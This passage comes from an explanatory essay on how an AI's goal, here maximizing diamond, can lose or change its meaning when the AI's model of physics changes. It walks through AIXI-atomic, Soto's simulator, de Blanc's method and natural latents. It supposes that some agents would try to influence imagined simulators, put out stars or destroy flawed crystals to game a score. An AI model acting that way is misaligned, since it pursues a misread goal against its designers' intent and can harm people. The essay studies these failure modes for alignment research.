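An agent with a more modern theory, in which electrons obey quantum field theory and nuclei are charged points, would expect that theory to fail above some cutoff energy. Precise measurements of atomic spectra would also show it small effects of the nuclei's size. But it could easily misjudge where the theory fails. The lowest excited state of carbon-12 is at 4.44 million eV, while helium at 200 million kelvin, which fuses readily, has only about 26,000 eV per particle. Tunnelling lets nuclei react at energies where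 a theory of point-like nuclei seems safe. Even if the agent placed the cutoff correctly, it would learn only where its predictions stop, not that carbon could be made beyond that point.

The agent has better clues in ordinary observations. Carroll counts sunlight as part of everyday life, although explaining it takes more extreme physics. If the Sun were made of carbon and oxygen in the right proportions for burning, it could shine at its present brightness for only about 1,500 years. Slow contraction under gravity could power it for some 20 million years, but Earth's rocks and fossils record a far longer history. An agent that accepted this evidence would conclude that the Sun has a source of energy missing from its model, and a diamond maximizer would have good reason to investigate. How it interpreted the results would depend on which explanations it could consider.

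### AIXI-atomic

Arbital describes an agent that can consider only the wrong explanations. The starting point is AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI receives percepts (observations and rewards) and sends out actions. Its hypotheses are, roughly, all the computer programs that could be turning its actions into its percepts. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives the natural choice of starting weight for a hypothesis as

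$$w = 2^{-K}$$

where $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for it, so every extra bit halves the weight. AIXI drops the hypotheses that its percepts contradict and picks the actions with the highest expected reward under those that remain. As *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains, no other agent does better on average over all computable environments weighted in this way. Nobody could run AIXI, because it needs unlimited computing power. A finite version, AIXI-*tl*, considers only programs shorter than $l$ bits that finish within a time $t$.

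AIXI cannot be told to make diamonds, because its hypotheses are programs with no known meaning beyond their outputs, which predict what its webcam will show. One program might contain a model of every atom on Earth, but no general rule would find the diamonds in it. Rewarding AIXI for pictures of diamonds would lead it to put pictures in front of its webcam. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI from rewards to a much wider class of goals, but these are still goals about the history of actions and percepts, which doesn't include diamonds the agent never observes.

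Arbital's next step is to allow only hypotheses that people can read. The agent, AIXI-atomic, considers only simulated universes made of classical atoms. Every simulation represents each atom as an object with a number for its element, followed by a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The utility function counts the carbon atoms (number 6) whose lists contain exactly four other carbon atoms, and it can run on any future of any universe the agent considers.

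Classical physics gets even some everyday phenomena wrong, implying, for instance, that a hot object gives off unlimited ultraviolet light. So we assume the programmers add whatever special rules they need to reproduce everything they have observed so far. A universe of atoms also doesn't specify where the agent is, so Arbital supposes that each simulated universe contains one indestructible computer running the agent, and that the agent knows how to translate simulated light striking the webcam into webcam data.

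The agent then works like AIXI. It weights the atomic universes by simplicity and by how well they fit its observations. For each possible action $a$ it calculates the expected amount of diamond,

$$\sum_h P(h)\, D(h, a)$$

where $P(h)$ is the current probability of universe $h$ and $D(h,a)$ is the diamond that universe would contain over some finite period, assuming the agent goes on choosing in the same way. It takes the action with the largest total.

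AIXI-atomic should behave like the chemical planner, turning existing carbon into diamond, until it meets evidence that its rules don't cover. Nuclear experiments would supply such evidence. A person would conclude from the results that a carbon atom is an atom with six protons in its nucleus. AIXI-atomic can't, because it has no hypothesis in which atoms have parts. According to Arbital, the simplest atomic universe that fits the results contains an enormous computer, built of classical atoms, that simulates nuclear and quantum physics and feeds the output to the agent's webcam.

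The agent makes this choice because it gives simpler explanations more weight. The alternative is a universe without the computer, in which the atoms happened to start in exactly the arrangement that produces the observed readings. If the experiments yield $n$ bits that the atomic rules can't predict, describing that arrangement takes about $n$ extra bits, which reduces the explanation's weight by a factor of $2^n$. Describing the computer and the physics it simulates takes a fixed number of bits, however many experiments follow. Once $n$ exceeds that number, the explanation with the computer has more weight, and each further bit doubles the ratio between the two weights.

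AIXI-atomic now regards the Sun, the laboratories and every diamond anybody has seen as data in the giant computer's memory. None of them are type-6 objects, so they add nothing to its utility. The agent counts only diamonds in the universe outside the computer, and it chooses its actions for their effect there. According to Arbital, it is not obvious what this would look like. The agent might try to influence whoever it imagines running the simulation. It would have no reason to fuse our helium or leave our existing diamonds intact.

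The agent is wrong only about where the carbon is, and no experiment would correct that mistake. The simulation inside the imagined computer follows the true laws of physics, so the webcam shows exactly what the agent expects.

Arbital offers another way to see the failure. AIXI-atomic gives probability zero to every universe made of quarks. Imagine a second agent that believes in such universes but assigns the same utility to everything that could happen in them. The difference in expected diamond between two actions $a$ and $b$ is

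$$\sum_h P(h)\,\bigl[D(h,a) - D(h,b)\bigr]$$

A quark universe contributes nothing to this sum if either its probability or the bracket is zero. The two agents therefore act alike, so it is fair to describe AIXI-atomic as caring only about carbon that has no parts.

A commenter under the article objected that the problem is an artefact of the toy example. Diamond is so easy to define that people are tempted to write a model of the world by hand and point to the diamonds in it, which the commenter considered an obvious dead end even for diamond. The commenter argued that an agent that had learned from its observations what a word refers to could use the same learning process again when its model of physics changed. The objection is a good reason not to treat AIXI-atomic as a forecast, but the lesson about hypotheses still holds, and the commenter agreed that getting agents to care about things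 in the outside world is a real problem.

### Overlooking fusion is a much milder failure

A planner can miss fusion without any of this happening, because it has too little nuclear data or because its list of options leaves fusion out. It then fills the solar system with real diamond made from existing carbon, and its only shortfall is that it makes less than it could have with fusion. Showing it a description of the triple-alpha process would be enough to change its plan.

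The same information makes AIXI-atomic lose interest in our universe. Before the nuclear experiments, it would have made as much diamond as chemistry allows. Afterwards it might make none, even though it has learned something true and its webcam predictions have improved. An observer who saw only how the two agents behaved before the experiments could not tell them apart.

### Soto's simulator

Martin Soto, an alignment researcher, has proposed a way to get a diamond maximizer without giving any agent a goal. A computer with unlimited processing power simulates the whole universe and works out, for every possible AI design, how much diamond the future would contain if somebody built it. People then build the design that would lead to the most diamond.

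The simulation would use the best available laws for the macroscopic world, which Soto stretches to include molecules. To find out which universe we live in, the computer would simulate many versions of the early universe for billions of years each and discard those that conflict with known facts and sensor readings. It would then try every possible content of a supercomputer's memory, sealed in a box until the simulated moment of release. Soto put the chance of the whole idea working at no more than 15 per cent.

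He saw that a simulator that models nothing smaller than molecules might not reliably recognise diamond. He suggested switching to a rough atomic model wherever carbon is concentrated, or identifying diamond by its large-scale properties. Either might let the simulator count diamond, but neither would let it model fusion. Consider a design that puts a tenth of its carbon into fusion reactors. In the simulation, the reactors heat helium but never turn it into carbon, so the design scores 10 per cent less than one without reactors. In reality it would make hundreds of times as much diamond. Every plan that uses fusion scores too low, and the more a plan invests in fusion, the lower it scores.

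Soto accepts a general version of this problem, noting that a design that exploits physics missing from the simulator will do badly in simulation and won't be selected. Fusion is a striking case because people have understood it for decades, and the simulator would omit it only because of its chosen level of detail.

The search would not expose the error. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) warns that planning inside a learned model amounts to searching for the model's mistakes, since a plan can look excellent only because the model is wrong. This applies to mistakes that raise a plan's score, but a mistake that lowers the score stays hidden because the search discards the plans it affects. Soto also averages each design's score over many slightly altered universes, which favours general designs over ones that depend on small details. These universes differ in the states of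 their particles but share the same laws, so fusion fails in all of them.

The first stage of the proposal might catch the problem. The early universe contained almost no carbon. If simulated elements can't change into one another, the simulated universe still contains almost none billions of years later, and no version of it includes an Earth with coal, trees or people. The computer would reject every candidate. In that case, Soto advises improving the physics and trying again, which would presumably lead the physicists to add nuclear reactions.

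In the spirit of Soto's suggestion to use empirical facts in place of finer physics, they could also patch the simulator with a rule that stars of a given mass shine and produce carbon at the observed rates. The simulated universe would then be roughly right, and the simulator might correctly predict the carbon produced by a design that built new stars. It would still predict none from a reactor, because no natural star resembles one.

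The chosen machine might discover fusion once it was running in the real world. Soto expects it to be a general-purpose intelligence, which could study nuclear physics as people have. But the selection slightly favors designs that never investigate nuclei, because time spent doing so in the simulation is wasted.

### Multi-level maps

Arbital's remedy is the multi-level map, which lets an agent change theories to suit the task. For diamond, two levels would solve much of the problem. The lower level contains nuclei with definite numbers of protons and neutrons, and the upper level contains atoms with permanent labels. The agent uses the upper level for any step in which it expects a negligible number of nuclei to change. For a fusion step, it moves to the lower level, calculates how many nuclei end up with six protons, and enters that number in the upper level as carbon atoms once the material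 has cooled.

Engineers do this without a theory of it. Arbital calls for a theory and suggests starting with only two levels, perhaps for something as simple as a half adder, a small circuit that adds two binary digits. The agent should be able to fill in the lower level only where it needs to, and both levels should allow for uncertainty. Most importantly, the theory should provide a general language for describing maps between levels, rather than a single handwritten map, and a way to assign these maps probabilities that change with evidence, so that the agent can find a new map when its old one fails.

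By 2026, researchers had made the most progress on relating two existing models, a field called causal abstraction. Its basic test compares two answers. One comes from intervening in the detailed model and translating the result into the coarse model's terms, and the other from translating the intervention first and then running the coarse model. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) points out that when models agree in this way, a reasoner can change levels to suit the question. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) studies measures of how far a coarse model falls short. For an atomic model, such a measure should be close to zero for mixing chemicals in a flask and large for heating helium to 200 million kelvin, so the agent could use it to tell when to switch models. But calculating the measure requires already having the nuclear model.

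Other work studies where the upper level's concepts come from. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents whose models make the same predictions but may explain them with different hidden quantities. They prove that a quantity in one model is guaranteed to carry over to the other if it accounts for everything that separate parts of the data have in common and can be determined from any one part alone. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas, since any large sample reveals it and the samples are otherwise independent. An atom's element might qualify within chemistry, because both its spectrum and its reactions reveal it. The theorem doesn't cover hot helium, because atomic and nuclear models make different predictions about it. Such quantities also don't always exist. *Condensation*, an essay by Abram Demski, presents a related theory of concepts by Sam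 Eisenstat. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that the field has the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers.

Engineers have built systems that plan at several levels, though the levels usually differ in timescale, not in physics. In *H-JEPA*, Zhang, Terver and Rabbat (2026) trained a system whose top level plans in large steps and passes each predicted result down as a target for the level below. With three levels, its success rate in a simulated maze rose from 18 to 73 per cent, and it used less computing power for planning. *Mind the Gap* (2026), however, found no improvement on long tasks from adding a higher level to an existing planner without retraining it.

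Language models already work on both chemistry and nuclear physics. The agent in *Can Autonomous LLM Agents Execute Multireference Quantum Chemistry Calculations?* (2026), which runs on Claude Opus 5, makes all the substantive chemical decisions in its calculations. *Machine Learning Meets High-Energy Nuclear Physics* (2026) describes agents that reproduce published particle-physics measurements from public collider data. A system trained on that much physics would be unlikely to overlook helium fusion. But it learned to move between the atomic and nuclear levels from examples, and nobody has written down the rule it follows or shown that "carbon" would keep its meaning if the system revised its physics.

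## Whether a goal about crystals still guides the agent during fusion

The diamond count is zero in a fusing plasma, whatever the agent does there. The goal can still guide the agent, because a planner judges each action by its consequences, including distant ones. Let $u(s)$ be the number of atoms in diamond when the world is in state $s$, and let $s'$ be the state that follows action $a$. The value of being in state $s$ is then

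$$V(s) = u(s) + \max_a \mathbb{E}\,[V(s')]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the expected value. Helium at 200 million kelvin has $u = 0$ but a very high $V$, because the agent can turn it into crystals later. $V$ also separates good ways of running the plasma from bad ones. At 1,000 g/cm³, for example, removing the carbon at intervals has more than twice the value of letting the helium burn out, although neither method makes any diamond during the burning.

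The goal can guide the agent through fusion only if the agent forecasts far enough ahead. An agent whose forecasts stop after a century would foresee the resources a thousand-year fusion project uses but none of the diamond it makes, so it would never begin the project.

Where the agent looks for diamond is a separate question from where its plan takes the matter. Let $D$ be the conditions in which "diamond" has a clear meaning, which requires atoms with electrons of their own that can form bonds. Cold hydrogen gas is inside $D$ and has a diamond count of zero. A plasma is outside $D$. These conditions have to apply to each piece of matter separately. If they applied to the world as a whole, the agent would be outside $D$ from the start, because the Sun is a plasma and contains nearly all the mass in the solar system.

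### Four ways to score a plasma

Yudkowsky's definition gives a plasma a score of zero. Designers who thought only about chemistry might have written a different rule, or none.

If the plasma stage scores zero, it is only a delay, and the agent accepts it whenever the extra carbon is worth the wait. Zero is a safe choice here because the diamond count can't go lower. If the designers also subtracted a point for every flawed crystal, the score could be negative, and the agent might vaporize its flawed crystals to raise the score to zero instead of repairing them.

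If the score is undefined, the agent can't add it to anything. Every plan has some small chance of making a plasma somewhere, if only in a spark, so the agent might be unable to rank any plans. The outcome would depend on how the program handles the error. The program might stop, discard the plan, or skip the moments without a score. If the agent adds up diamond over time, skipping those moments has the same effect as scoring them zero. If the goal were the average amount of diamond, skipping them would mean the delay didn't lower the score. A plan with 999,999 years of plasma followed by one year with 360 times the original diamond would average 360 times the original amount, because only the last year would count.

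A goal can also become undefined permanently. Tegmark imagines an AI that is told to maximize the number of human souls that go to heaven and then discovers that souls don't exist. Nothing the AI does could make that goal meaningful again, whereas "diamond" regains its meaning as soon as the carbon cools.

The designers could also forbid the agent to leave $D$. The agent would then discard the fusion plan and make diamond only from existing carbon, but the effect depends on the ban's exact wording. A ban on taking matter out of $D$ doesn't cover gas from the Sun, which is already outside $D$. The agent could lift that gas, keep it hot and fuse it, though it couldn't fuse Jupiter's cold hydrogen. A ban on plasma anywhere would give the agent a reason to put out the stars. If the ban applied only to the agent's own actions, the agent could still wait for stars to make carbon and collect it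 afterwards.

The last option is to extrapolate the formula to conditions its designers never considered. This is harmless if the formula checks for covalent bonds. But suppose the designers had used a quicker test, which counts a carbon nucleus as diamond whenever at least four others lie within 160 picometres. The test works for diamond, where each atom has four neighbours 154 picometres away, and it excludes graphite, where each atom has only three neighbours within range. But in pure carbon plasma at 1,000 g/cm³, each nucleus has about 860 others within that distance, so the test would count every nucleus as diamond.

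The table shows scores for three plans over a million years under each rule. The agent gives up its existing diamond at the start, has 360 times as much carbon after 90,000 years, and takes another 10,000 years to cool and crystallize it. Each score is the total time spent as diamond, in millions of years, per carbon atom the agent started with. The scores are this report's own calculations.

| Score outside $D$ | No fusion | Fuse, then crystallize | Fuse, then keep the carbon hot and dense |
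|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1 | 324 | 0 |
| Undefined | 1 | No value | No value |
| Forbidden | 1 | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Extrapolated with the distance test | 1 | 324 | 328 |

With the distance test, the agent does best by never making a crystal, because cooling the carbon would mean losing 10,000 years of what it considers diamond.

### When the excursion is harmless

The agent can leave $D$ without damage to its goal if three conditions hold. ("Damage" here means damage to the goal. Anybody who lived near the dismantled star would see the matter differently.)

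The goal must not be defined so that anything along the way counts as diamond when it isn't. A false positive gives the agent a reason to stop at that stage. The hot carbon does this under the distance test, and the crystals in white dwarfs would pass the same test. BC8 is a less serious case, because it satisfies even the correct formula, and whether it is a false positive depends on what the designers wanted. Missing some real diamond for a while does less harm, since it only makes the plan look slightly worse than it is.

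The agent also needs a reliable way to work out the chemistry of what fusion produces. It must predict how many nuclei will end up with six protons, and know that each will pick up six electrons as it cools and then bond like any other carbon atom. Without this, fusion would look to the agent like a waste of helium, as it would in Soto's simulator. Getting the chemistry wrong could be worse. For example, an agent that identified elements only by the mass of the nucleus would mistake nitrogen-14 for carbon-14.

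Finally, the plan has to end inside $D$ and stay there long enough to make up for the delay. An agent that put all the carbon from a converted Sun in one place would satisfy the first two conditions but fail this one, because the carbon would collapse into a white dwarf.

Yudkowsky's definition and ordinary nuclear physics can together meet all three conditions. The definition gives a plasma the right score, physicists know how nuclei turn back into atoms, and the agent can divide its carbon among bodies small enough to remain diamond. Fusion then poses no special problem for an agent that has had both the definition and the physics from the start. An agent that learns the physics later must first decide what its goal means in the new theory.

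### Which atoms are carbon

Suppose the agent's designers knew only chemistry and told it to count "carbon atoms". When it discovers nuclei, at least three readings fit everything it has seen so far. Carbon could be any atom with six protons, any atom that behaves chemically as carbon does, or any atom that was already carbon when the agent started. In a world without nuclear reactions, the three readings pick out the same atoms. Fusion and radioactive decay separate them:

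| Atom | Has six protons | Behaves like carbon | Was carbon at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon-12 from coal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Carbon-12 from fusion, after cooling | Yes | Yes | No |
| The same nucleus while still in the plasma | Yes | No | No |
| Carbon-14 from wood | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The nitrogen atom it decays into | No | No | Yes, read literally |

An agent that identifies carbon by counting protons gains from transmutation and can keep track of its carbon even in a plasma. An agent that identifies carbon by its chemical behaviour loses track of it in a plasma, since bare nuclei have no chemistry, but still gains from transmutation because the new atoms behave like any other carbon once they cool. Its designers would have to describe that behaviour precisely, because silicon also forms four bonds and crystallizes in the same pattern as diamond.

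An agent that counts only original carbon gains nothing from fusion. It could understand nuclear physics perfectly and would still behave like the chemical planner. Besides counting some nitrogen as carbon, its definition would be hard to apply because it requires the agent to track individual atoms. If a carbon nucleus breaks into three alpha particles in a hot plasma and three alpha particles later form a carbon nucleus, there is no physical way to tell whether they are the same three, because alpha particles are identical.

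The proton reading is what philosophers of science call a bridge law, a statement that links a term in one theory to a term in another. The philosophy thesis *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016) argues that researchers have treated several different problems as one, and that cases with a bridge law may be the easiest to solve. "Carbon atoms are atoms with six protons" looks like an easy case, but observations of natural carbon fully support all three readings, so the agent needs some further reason to choose this one.

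Arbital illustrates the choice with isotopes. Once the agent knows about neutrons, it can ask whether carbon-14, which bonds like ordinary carbon but is heavier, counts as carbon. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. People who already knew how much they cared about humans and rocks had to decide how much to care about something in between. Facts about chimpanzee brains don't determine how much people should care about chimpanzees, so redefining "person" in terms of brain parts hides a moral decision.

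The second most common form of carbon is carbon-13, at about one per cent, and not carbon-14, as Arbital's technical tutorial on the subject states. Carbon-14 occurs only in trace amounts. The isotope question therefore matters a little more. If the agent decided that only carbon-12 counts, an atom in natural diamond would add to the total only if it and all four of its neighbours were carbon-12. About 5 per cent of the atoms would fail that test until the agent sorted the isotopes. That loss is small, and helium fusion makes carbon-12 anyway. If the agent decided instead that only original carbon counts, it would lose more than 99 per cent of the diamond it could make.

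### De Blanc's method

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the first published method for carrying a goal into a new model. De Blanc calls it an ontological crisis when an agent replaces its model of the world and its goal may have no clear meaning in the new one. His method applies to models with a finite number of states. In each model, a matrix $T^x$ gives the probabilities of moving between states when the agent takes action $x$, and a matrix $A$ gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state.

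The method looks for a map $\phi$ that turns each state of the new model into a mixture of states of the old one. If $U_0$ is the old utility function, the new one is

$$U_1(s) = \sum_{r} \phi(r \mid s)\, U_0(r)$$

where $r$ runs over the old states. To find $\phi$, the method also looks for a map $\psi$ in the opposite direction and chooses the pair that lets each model imitate the other as well as possible. In practice the agent could translate a new state into the old model, predict the effect of an action there, and translate the answer back. The result should match what the new model predicts directly. The sensor readings should match as well. With subscripts 0 and 1 for the old and new models, the best pair minimizes

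$$\sum_x \left[\mathrm{KL}(T_1^x \,\|\, \psi T_0^x \phi) + \mathrm{KL}(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x \psi)\right] + \mathrm{KL}(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi) + \mathrm{KL}(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\psi)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one set of probabilities approximates another. (The printed formula has an extra matrix in each sensor term that doesn't fit the dimensions. The version above follows de Blanc's description in words.)

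De Blanc tried this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four squares and then learns that it has five. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. A simple search from ten random starting points found a map that matches each old end with the same end of the new corridor and splits the new middle square about equally between the two old middle squares, so the translated goal is still to stand at the right-hand end.

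A toy version of the carbon problem needs only one atom, which is either carbon or something else, and two actions, waiting and fusing. A sensor shows which kind of atom it is. Carbon has a utility of 1 and anything else has 0. In the old model neither action changes the atom, while in the new model fusing turns other atoms into carbon:

$$T_0^{\text{fuse}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad T_1^{\text{fuse}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

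Each column is a starting state, first "other" and then "carbon". De Blanc's method rejects the obvious translation, which matches carbon with carbon and other with other, because the divergence between the two models is then infinite. The old model gives fusing another atom into carbon a probability of 0, and the new one gives it a probability of 1.

The best pair of maps avoids this by mixing the categories. By this report's calculation, the new model's carbon maps to 80 per cent old carbon and 20 per cent old "other", while the new "other" maps entirely to old "other". Carbon therefore gets a utility of 0.8 and other atoms get 0. Because there are only two values, this rescaling changes none of the agent's choices, and the agent fuses the atom, as intended.

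The answer becomes less satisfactory if the new model also records where each carbon atom came from. Its states are then "other", "original carbon" and "fused carbon". Fused carbon gives the same sensor reading as original carbon, which suggests matching it with carbon. But it started as another kind of atom, and in the old model such atoms never change, which suggests matching it with "other". The old model's laws carry more weight than the sensor reading, so original carbon gets a utility of 1 and fused carbon only 0.22. The agent would still prefer fusion to nothing, but it would value a 360-fold increase in carbon as only an 80-fold one. Adding more actions to the model lowers the value of fused carbon further, because it adds terms for the laws but not for the sensors.

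The method has therefore moved part of the way towards "was carbon at the start" because the new model contains a detail that shouldn't matter. Such an error could easily escape notice. Pärnpuu reproduces a 2011 ranking in which the alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong considered heavy noise in the utility function the most dangerous possible outcome of an ontological crisis, partly because people would find it hard to detect. An agent that undervalues fused carbon would still make diamonds, and an observer might see the difference only in the risks and delays it accepted.

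The method also depends on the sensor more than it appears to. Without the sensor, nothing in the old model distinguishes carbon from "other", since both kinds of atom stay as they are. De Blanc requires that the names of the states make no difference, so the method could just as well match new carbon with old "other", and the agent would then try to avoid carbon.

The map also handles plasmas badly, because it must turn every new state into some mixture of old ones, even when the state has no counterpart among them. A plasma therefore gets an average of old utilities, which may be above zero. De Blanc suggests a different approach for later work, in which the designers give utilities for only some states of a single model and the agent extends them to the rest. That would be close to scoring states outside $D$ by extrapolation, with the same risk of false positives.

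De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it isn't practical for large models. He also assumes that the agent's sensors never change, but a diamond maximizer would probably discover nuclei by building new sensors.

### How hard is rebinding?

Rebinding means redefining the terms of a goal so that they refer to the intended things in a new model. Yudkowsky regards it as an open problem. According to Arbital, nobody has even a candidate formula for it. That seems a little too strong, because de Blanc proposed one, though it covers only a narrow class of models.

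Arbital suggests some approaches. One is to write a program that searches each new model for something with the right structure. For diamond, it might look for objects made of six each of three smaller things and bonded to four similar objects in a tetrahedron. This would find fused carbon, but it would miss carbon-13, which has a seventh neutron. Another approach defines diamonds as the causes of pictures of diamonds. The light that reached the camera and the geological pressure that formed the stone are also causes, so the agent would have to work out which cause the designers meant.

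The agent could also ask its programmers, but as Arbital points out, it would first have to find them in its new model. If it had defined programmers as made of carbon atoms, and its new theory has only quantum fields, it would have the same problem identifying programmers as it has identifying diamond.

Christiano's objection to AIXI-atomic is that an agent could relearn what a word refers to. He thinks the difficulty comes mostly from writing the goal by hand. He thought it more likely still that the agent's beliefs about the word would adjust by themselves and even help it interpret a new theory of physics. Six months later he still considered the objection serious and said that Bostrom had raised it independently. He added that everyone he had spoken to at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, fell back on a subtler justification when pressed, and that he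 knew of no published account of that justification.

Fusion gives some support to Christiano's view. A system that learned "carbon" from examples would need a reason to prefer one of the three readings, and a preference for useful explanations would probably provide one. The number of protons explains why carbon atoms behave alike, regardless of when they became carbon, so the system would probably count fused carbon without being told to. Its designers would still have to make the agent pursue whatever the learned word refers to.

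Roger Dearnaley, who writes about AI alignment, goes further and argues that identifying diamond isn't hard for any AI that includes a language model. Such a model contains information about diamond's crystal structure and optical properties, how many neutrons a carbon atom can have, the half-life of carbon-14, and how these facts relate. Even if the AI also had a very different model of the world, Dearnaley expects that the two networks of facts would match well in only one way, and that this match would locate "diamond" in the other model. He compares this with finding Newton's laws inside modern physics, where they appear as the approximation for large, slow objects.

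Turning this knowledge into a reward for training takes more work. Dearnaley sketches a specification that limits the proportion of carbon-14, leaves out atoms too close to the edge of a crystal or to a defect, and subtracts the diamond that would have existed if the AI had shut down immediately. He accepts that the specification may contain mistakes, but thinks there would be a finite number of them and that a crystallographer, a geologist and a jeweller could help find them. He also accepts that training might produce an AI with a different goal from the one specified.

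Dearnaley was told that a language model might well produce an AI that increases the amount of diamond in familiar contexts, but that maximizing diamond in unfamiliar ones is harder. He asked which part of his proposal would work only in familiar contexts. Fusion is a poor answer because textbooks describe its extreme conditions thoroughly, and a language model can explain why a carbon nucleus in a plasma isn't yet diamond. A better answer would be undiscovered physics. Another would be an arrangement of matter that satisfies every clause of the specification but that no crystallographer has thought of, since a maximizer would search for such arrangements.

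An AI can also know what people mean by a word without pursuing the thing it refers to. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* observes that people value things like friends and trees, which are concepts in their own models of the world. To act on those values, an AI has to connect its own goals to the same concepts, not just keep a record of them. A language model could correctly explain that fused carbon is carbon while the part of the system that chooses actions followed another rule.

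### When concepts translate between models

Dearnaley's argument assumes that "diamond" has a good match in any accurate model of the world. Wentworth and Lorell's recent theorem about natural latents gives conditions under which this must be true. The theorem doesn't cover hot helium, but it can apply to cold atoms, because a chemist's model and a nuclear model need to agree only about the observations in question.

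Let $X_1$ be the spectrum of a cold atom, $X_2$ its chemical reactions, and $\Lambda$ the element it belongs to. The theorem requires that

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

$$H(\Lambda \mid X_1) = H(\Lambda \mid X_2) = 0$$

The first line means that once the agent knows the element, the spectrum gives it no more information about the reactions. The second line, where $H$ is the remaining uncertainty in bits, means that either observation alone must reveal the element. If both lines hold, any model that predicts the same observations must contain the element, and nuclear physics does, as the number of protons. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that if a concept satisfies the first line but not the second, some other model could predict the same observations without containing that concept.

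Real concepts satisfy the conditions only approximately, and the guarantee weakens gradually as the approximation gets worse. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a biased coin flipped in two batches of 1,000. From the second batch, one can almost always tell whether heads or tails was more common in the first, with an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. The theorem then guarantees that anybody who knows the coin's bias can work out the same fact with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty.

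In another of their examples, a system changes unpredictably but conserves some quantity, and after a while everything else about it has been scrambled. The conserved quantity is then an approximate natural latent connecting the system's earlier and later states. Chemical reactions in a sealed flask conserve the number of carbon atoms, but fusion in a plasma can change that number while conserving baryon number. So "carbon" should translate well between models of the cold gas before fusion, and between models of the cold products afterwards, but it doesn't connect the gas with the products. The agent has to follow the protons and neutrons through the plasma and use nuclear physics to work out how many end up in carbon.

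The essay *Condensation* explains a theory by Sam Eisenstat that covers models with many concepts at different levels of generality. The theory treats concepts as notebooks that a clerk fetches to answer questions, and the best set of notebooks is the one that requires the least reading. Two people who organize the same information perfectly in this sense can translate between their systems. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (2026) shows that the agreement theorem for natural latents is a special case. In the general theory, a concept may translate only together with the more general concepts above it. For example, "carbon" might need "element". However, perfect organization isn't always possible, and the theory doesn't account for how much computation anything takes, which matters for an agent that has to plan.

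*Constituting What Counts*, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, argues that humans and AI systems each build their own picture of what exists, and that these pictures do not automatically align. It proposes building common ground where people can hold the AI's reasoning to what they care about.

Experiments so far show substantial but incomplete agreement between AI models. *SharedSAE* (2026) describes a single dictionary of internal features for four language models. In one test, a single label fitted all four models for 88 of the 90 features checked. Strengthening a feature also shifted every model towards the same concept. According to the paper, this doesn't prove that a feature has exactly the same effect in each model.

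How closely models of matter agree depends on how familiar the matter is to them. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the internal representations of 59 models, including interatomic potentials, protein models and language models. On materials like those in the training data, the representations became more alike as the models got better at predicting energies. Nearly all of the models trained on materials also represented large, complex molecules in much the same way, but the shared representation left out information needed to describe those molecules accurately.

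Agreement between models therefore doesn't prove understanding. If several such models gave the same score to an unfamiliar form of carbon, they might all be missing the same information. The molecules in the test were still ordinary cold matter with intact chemical bonds, and a plasma at 200 million kelvin is much further from what these models have learned.
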